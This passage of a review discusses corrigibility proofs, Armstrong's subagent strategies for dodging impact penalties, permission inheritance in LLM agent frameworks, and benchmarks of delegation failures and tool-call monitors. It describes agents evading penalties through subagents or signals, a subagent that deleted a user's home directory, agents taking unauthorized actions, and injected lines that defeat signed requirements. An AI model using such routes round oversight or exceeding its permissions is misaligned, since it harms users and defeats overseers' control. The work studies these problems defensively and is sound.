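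Nayebi proves that in a single step, the best policy always waits for approval, preserves its off switch, tells the truth and has no measured impact. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible. The proof assumes that the task score is bounded and that a truthful message with no impact is always available. It doesn't assume a rational human, but the human is guaranteed to benefit only if they switch the agent off whenever shutdown would be better. If an overseer approves everything, even a perfectly corrigible agent can do harm. Waiting at every step also brings back the problem of too many approval requests.

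The proof also assumes that waiting never affects the off switch, but a human could approve an action that damages the switch. With the weights above, a 30% chance of breaking the switch lowers the second term by 1.5 points, while the task score could rise by 2.

The author describes the first four terms as local one-step tests whose best action doesn't depend on predictions about the future. This is clearly true of deference, which depends only on the agent's own choice. But the switch and impact terms compare the agent's current beliefs with its predicted beliefs one step later, so they need a short forecast. If one of the auxiliary measures is reachability, the impact term contains longer forecasts too. The impact term also uses the current state as its baseline, which can penalize an agent for accepting shutdown, so the deference term has to outweigh the impact term.

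Over several steps, the agent maximizes the discounted sum of all five terms. A lie now could then pay off if it led to higher scores later, even though each term looks only one step ahead. To rule this out, the proof requires the margin by which each safety term wins in a single step to exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) · γ/(1 − γ)

which is the most that all later steps could add. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for discount factors below one third when c = −1, and that larger ones require clipping the rewards.

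The limit on the discount factor γ appears to be even lower. The margin for the impact term is less than α₄, but the weights add up to more than 4α₄. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ must be below 1/9. A reward two steps away is then worth about 1% of an immediate one, whereas the AUP experiments used γ = 0.996. The proof doesn't show how clipping would preserve the margins.

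If the terms are learned and therefore inexact, the bound on the chance of a violation grows in proportion to their errors. The bound is also multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, a sum with one term for each of the T steps. For γ = 0.05 and five steps, this sum is about 168,000, so the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny.

Nayebi addresses drift with a meter that runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much control humans have lost. The agent may not take any action expected to raise the meter more than doing nothing would. This sets the allowance per step to zero, so small permitted losses can't add up, as long as the designer has rated the risk of each action correctly. But the guarantee about random fluctuations is weak, since it only limits the probability that the meter passes 0.5 within 100 steps to e^(−0.25/200), or 99.9%.

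A strict ordering of goals can also keep the agent from ever getting to the task, because it may always find a way to make the off switch slightly more likely to work. Finite weights avoid this, but they allow trades such as making the switch less reliable to do better on the task. Even if the weights are right, someone still has to train an agent that maximizes these terms and doesn't look for ways around them.

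Checking such an agent afterwards is also difficult. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The paper includes no experiments with the full system, and Nayebi acknowledges that the risk of reward hacking now depends on the quality of the scores. Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness and impact with methods that work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, and leaves agents that use tools for hours to future work.

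## Delegation to other agents

A robot can lower an impact penalty without giving up its task by disabling some of its own movements. It can often do better by building a second robot to carry out the task. In a series of posts in February 2020, Stuart Armstrong worked out when this succeeds, and he collected the results in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

### Doing nothing while a second robot works

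Armstrong's argument starts from a gap in the stepwise inaction baseline. In a deterministic world, the penalty is zero whenever the agent's last action was a no-op, because the actual and baseline states are then identical. Once a subagent is working on the task, the original agent can keep taking no-ops, so only building the subagent can incur a penalty. A careful agent can build one without a penalty.

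Armstrong notes in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that doing nothing incurs zero penalty under every deviation measure, because the states being compared are identical. Whether building another agent also incurs no penalty depends on the measure, and Armstrong uses a small grid to show how this can happen.

The agent earns one point the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty tracks a single auxiliary reward, which is one point the first time any robot steps on a red button. The agent starts eight moves from the red button, so with a discount factor of 0.9, its attainable value for that reward is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

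The short route to the blue button passes next to the red one. If the agent takes this route itself, its attainable value rises to 0.90, and the stepwise penalties along the way add up to 0.47. It then goes through a one-way door and can no longer reach the red button, which adds another 0.90 if the penalty also counts losses.

Suppose the agent instead assembles a subagent from three parts lying nearby, attaching the legs last. While the agent works, it stays eight moves from the red button, as it would after a no-op. Its attainable value is 0.43 either way, so the penalty is zero. The agent programs the subagent to wait two turns and then do whatever the task requires. Because of this wait, the subagent can't get in the agent's way, so switching it on doesn't change the attainable value either. The agent then does nothing. Its total penalty is zero, and the subagent can take the short route.

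### Penalties that refer to one agent

Under the inaction baseline, it matters whether the penalty is indexical. A non-indexical penalty depends only on the state of the world, such as the number of broken vases, so it rises whether the agent or its subagent breaks a vase that would otherwise be intact.

AUP is indexical because it measures one particular agent's abilities. Suppose the penalty in the grid counts only gains above the starting value of 0.43. To avoid it, the agent has to stay at least eight moves from the red button, which leaves only a winding corridor of 28 moves. The point for the blue button is then worth 0.9²⁸ = 0.05. A subagent can take the short route in nine moves, which makes the point worth 0.39. This route passes within one move of the red button, but there is no penalty because AUP counts only the agent's own attainable value, and the agent is still eight moves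 away. Building the subagent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

The agent has to give up some control. If it could tell the subagent to go south and press the red button, its attainable value would rise to 0.90 and it would incur a penalty of 0.47. It therefore has to finalize the subagent's program before the subagent can move. The subagent also has to avoid pressing the red button, because otherwise the agent could obtain the auxiliary reward just by waiting. The penalty has weakened in the same way as with self-restriction.

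A penalty for lost power is harder to avoid. Suppose the agent is 15 moves from the red button and has to give its only pair of legs to the subagent. If the subagent then acts independently and never presses the red button, the agent's attainable value falls from 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21 to zero. To prevent this, the agent has to keep the subagent obedient and close enough to the red button to be sent there.

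Armstrong summarizes the results as follows.

| Penalty | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | neutralized | holds |
| Indexical, for lost power | neutralized | holds |
| Indexical, for gained power | neutralized | mostly neutralized |

Relative reachability belongs in the second row because it penalizes an agent for losing access to states. The problem is more serious for AUP because limiting gains in power was one of its main purposes.

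These results come from worked examples and a mathematical argument, not from trained agents. With many auxiliary rewards, the subagent has to keep many values at their baseline at once. Armstrong acknowledges that this is a lot of constraints, but he expects a capable agent to meet them because it also has many more actions to choose from.

### Krakovna's replies

Victoria Krakovna pointed out in the comments that a stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts misses every delayed effect, whether or not a subagent causes it. With rollouts, the model also predicts what the subagent will do while the agent does nothing.

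Suppose the subagent will break a vase five steps after the agent switches it on, and the penalty depends on whether the vase is intact. Without rollouts, the penalty compares outcomes after only one step, so switching the subagent on carries no penalty. With rollouts and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent immediately incurs a penalty of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Rollouts help only if the subagent affects something the penalty measures. In Armstrong's grid, the subagent avoids the red button, so the rollout shows no change. Krakovna suggested adding an auxiliary reward for reaching any state that differs from the one before the subagent was created. An agent that does nothing never earns this reward, but a subagent earns it by moving anything.

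Armstrong replied that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that begins when the agent builds the subagent. The last column of the table then applies, including its weakness in handling gained power. In his original example, the subagent still can't press the red button but can learn to teleport.

In a further comment on the same post, Armstrong said he thought Krakovna's extra reward would require a general way to identify subagents, a problem he considers unsolved and perhaps unsolvable. He also argued that penalizing the agent for building a subagent may not prevent it, because designers set the penalty weight low enough for the agent to do something useful, and building a subagent might carry a lower penalty than any safe way of doing the job.

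Krakovna answered that the model only has to recognize the state before the subagent existed. She agreed that the size of the penalty matters and that an agent can gain by switching to an inaction baseline, as in the winding road example.

In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong considered a subagent that behaves well only in the simulation. A rollout simulates the agent following some fixed policy. The agent could program the subagent to behave as long as the agent follows that policy, and to act freely once the agent deviates from it, for example by making a small movement as a signal. Krakovna doubted that a subagent could keep every auxiliary value at its baseline unless it did nothing.

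A reader of the illustrated post found another flaw. The signal is itself an action, so the subagent would act freely in a rollout that starts just after the signal, and the agent would be penalized for signalling. Armstrong corrected the post. If the rollout assumes inaction and the agent really does nothing, the subagent can't distinguish the simulation from reality, so the trick fails.

Even so, rollouts penalize the agent for the subagent only once, based on a forecast made before the subagent acts. If that forecast is wrong, later comparisons don't correct it, because the agent is then doing nothing, so its stepwise penalty stays at zero. Under an inaction baseline that runs from the start, unpredicted damage still counts once it happens.

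### A boulder, a program and a hired person

The penalty could include the subagent's abilities, but Armstrong objects that this requires deciding what counts as a subagent. A boulder that the agent has set rolling could also take the short route. Its momentum would keep it from turning south, just as a fixed program would keep a robot from doing so. It isn't clear why the penalty should count the abilities of one and not the other.

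A constraint on the state of the world avoids this question. A robot that rolls a boulder into a vase obeys the rule "the robot must not hit the vase" but breaks the rule "the vase must stay intact unless it would have broken anyway". Similarly, if the robot leaves a program running that deletes a folder at midnight, a rule about the folder covers the deletion, but a rule about the robot's own deletions doesn't.

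Delegation to people is harder to handle. Suppose the robot hires a cleaner, who drops the vase. The vase would have stayed intact without the robot, so the second rule counts the breakage in full, even if the robot chose the cleaner carefully. One reader asked who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, and noted that the answer depends partly on the son's age. Turner replied that responsibility is a red herring in measuring impact. That is reasonable if the aim is only to measure how much the world has changed, but a designer who wants the robot to work with people also has to decide which of those people's choices should count against the robot.

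Counting everyone's abilities would create a further problem. Another suggestion in the discussion was to drop AUP's comparison with inaction. The reader who raised it warned that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, which would again be interference.

### What subagents inherit

Language-model agents now routinely delegate work. A main agent divides a task, writes instructions for its subagents and combines their results. Software enforces some limits on this work, such as a ban on a particular tool, but others appear only in the user's request, such as "prepare the payments but don't send them".

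Subagents usually inherit the main agent's software permissions, including loose ones. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a rule that denies a tool applies in every permission mode of the company's agent software. But if the main agent is allowed to act without approval, so are all its subagents, and a developer can't change this for an individual subagent. The page warns that subagents may have different instructions and behave less cautiously than the main agent.

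OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a similar arrangement for the coding agent Codex. Subagents inherit the sandbox policy that limits what the main agent can access. They also inherit permission changes the user makes during a session, even if a subagent's own settings differ. By default, a subagent can't create further subagents.

Anthropic explains that a subagent normally starts a new conversation. A limit stated in the user's request therefore reaches the subagent only if the main agent repeats it or the subagent's standing instructions include it.

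*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an incident in which an agent's permissions were broader than the user's request. In July 2026, a user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent that had full access to the file system, although the request had not authorized that access.

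Other software may offer less protection. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examined four widely used agent frameworks and found that three had no built-in way to confine subagents, while the fourth had a partial one. The paper also describes a commercial product based on its principles, which is a potential conflict of interest.

### Audits of delegated work

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026) introduced HarnessAudit, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues later used to test forecasts. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and passes messages between agents. The benchmark has 210 tasks from eight fields, including finance and healthcare, and its multi-agent version averages 4.6 agents per task. Each agent has its own permissions. The audit logs tool calls, messages, and access to files and records, and checks them against rules that the agents can't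 see.

A score of 1 means no violations. For tool use, the score was 0.91 with a single agent and 0.64 with several. For access to files and records, it fell from 0.85 to 0.63. The multi-agent systems scored 0.84 for contacting only permitted agents, but 0.58 for what the agents told each other, because they often shared information they should have withheld. On average, more than half the agents in a task committed at least one violation.

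These figures don't isolate the effect of delegation, because violations increased with the number of actions, and the multi-agent runs were longer and had more complicated permissions. Systems that completed more of their work also tended to break more rules. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completion and 0.34 for safety, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.77. Gemini had the best overall score, reported as 0.41 in the paper's results table but 0.32 in its text.

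*MasDrift* comes closer to isolating the effect of delegation by giving the same 600 tasks and tools to agents organized in different ways. Each task includes work the agents should do and actions the user has reserved for later approval. For example, the agents may check and prepare a batch of payments but not issue it. Nobody attacks or tries to mislead the system. The table shows averages for five models.

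| Organization | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tasks with all required work done |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Network of equal agents | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Supervisors on one level | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Supervisors on two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Supervisors on three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

A network of eight equal agents has as many workers as the three-level hierarchy but took unauthorized actions in fewer than 1% of tasks, so the number of agents doesn't explain the increase. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the supervisors, who restate the user's request before it reaches the agents with the tools. More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, however many levels there were. Deeper hierarchies didn't consistently lose more limits, but their workers more often took actions that the lost limits would have ruled out. Deeper hierarchies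 also made more tool calls, so depth may not be the only cause.

Cautious workers can hide a supervisor's failure to pass on the user's limit. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role in the supervisor hierarchies, it often failed to pass the limit down but took unauthorized actions in only 1.0% of tasks. With Sol as the lead and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano as the workers, the rate was 24.9%. Nano on its own averaged about 9%, so the mixed team did worse than either model alone, which testing only the lead model would have missed.

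### Requirements that turn into advice

A handoff can mention a limit and still weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vendor summary that needs a security review before anyone sends it. The first agent correctly reports that the approval is missing. But the handoff describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, so the next agent acknowledges that it's missing and tries to send the summary anyway.

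Sun and colleagues gave each of 64 handoffs to two models, which chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of cases. Adding a full description of the requirement, including who could approve the action and what to do in the meantime, reduced the rate to zero. Telling the models to check authorization, without repairing the handoffs, lowered the rate to 1.6%. However, 95.3% of those handoffs still failed to state the requirement properly, so an agent without that instruction could make the same mistake. An audit of only the final action would miss the damaged handoff.

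Main agents sometimes fail to pass on ordinary information too. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build software agents, 29 of 292 builds failed because the main agent knew a required detail but never passed it to a subagent. A main agent that doesn't mention a limit therefore may not be trying to avoid the limit.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more formal handoff. The main agent records each requirement in the user's request as a quotation and a condition that software can check. The system signs this list cryptographically, so that any change can be detected, and checks the final decision against it. Under attack, this reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's decisions that broke a requirement from 69.4% to 9.0%.

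Signing doesn't help if the list is wrong from the start. When an attacker added one line before the main agent wrote the list, the violation rate rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. An extra check before signing blocked all of these attacks, but it also refused 11% to 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. The researchers had derived the check's word lists from the fixed templates used in these attacks, so the check would probably do worse against new attacks.

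### Checking each call against the original request

Xu and colleagues compared two ways to enforce the user's limits. In both, a separate language model reads the original request and the list of tools, and writes a rule for each tool. A rule can allow the tool now, allow it only after approval, or forbid it. A monitor then checks every tool call.

In the first version, the monitor always uses the rules derived from the original request. In the second, each agent passes the rules to its subagents, and any agent may tighten but never loosen them. A subagent therefore can't have more authority than its parent, but it may be unable to do its job.

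Suppose a worker needs four tools, and each tool has a 90% chance of staying available at each handoff. After three handoffs, all four are still available only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). In the experiments, passing the rules along eliminated unauthorized actions but blocked up to 54.5% of necessary calls and reduced completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. Checking against the original request reduced unauthorized actions for every model configuration but didn't eliminate them. It blocked at most 3.5% of necessary calls and reduced completion by 1.6 percentage points overall.

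The main experiments automatically approved every call that the monitor referred to the user, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a user who sometimes refuses. The tasks were simulated office work, without attackers.

This monitor checks each call against the rules when a subagent makes it, so unlike an inaction rollout, it doesn't have to predict what the subagent will do. An agent can't evade the rules by creating a subagent and then doing nothing, because the rules apply to every agent that uses the tools. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a monitor must approve even the creation of a new subagent.

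*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that passes spending limits and a record of earlier actions from one agent to the next, to catch harm that builds up over several calls. A subagent doesn't get a fresh budget, and the system can refuse a call that would be harmless alone but forbidden in combination with earlier ones. In tests on AgentDojo, the system lowered the agents' usefulness by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings.

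These monitors cover only the tools they control. If a user forbids an agent to delete a folder but lets it send email, the agent can email a colleague and ask them to delete it. The monitor doesn't block the email because it is permitted, and the colleague deletes the folder with their own permissions. A check on the folder would detect the loss, but only after the deletion.
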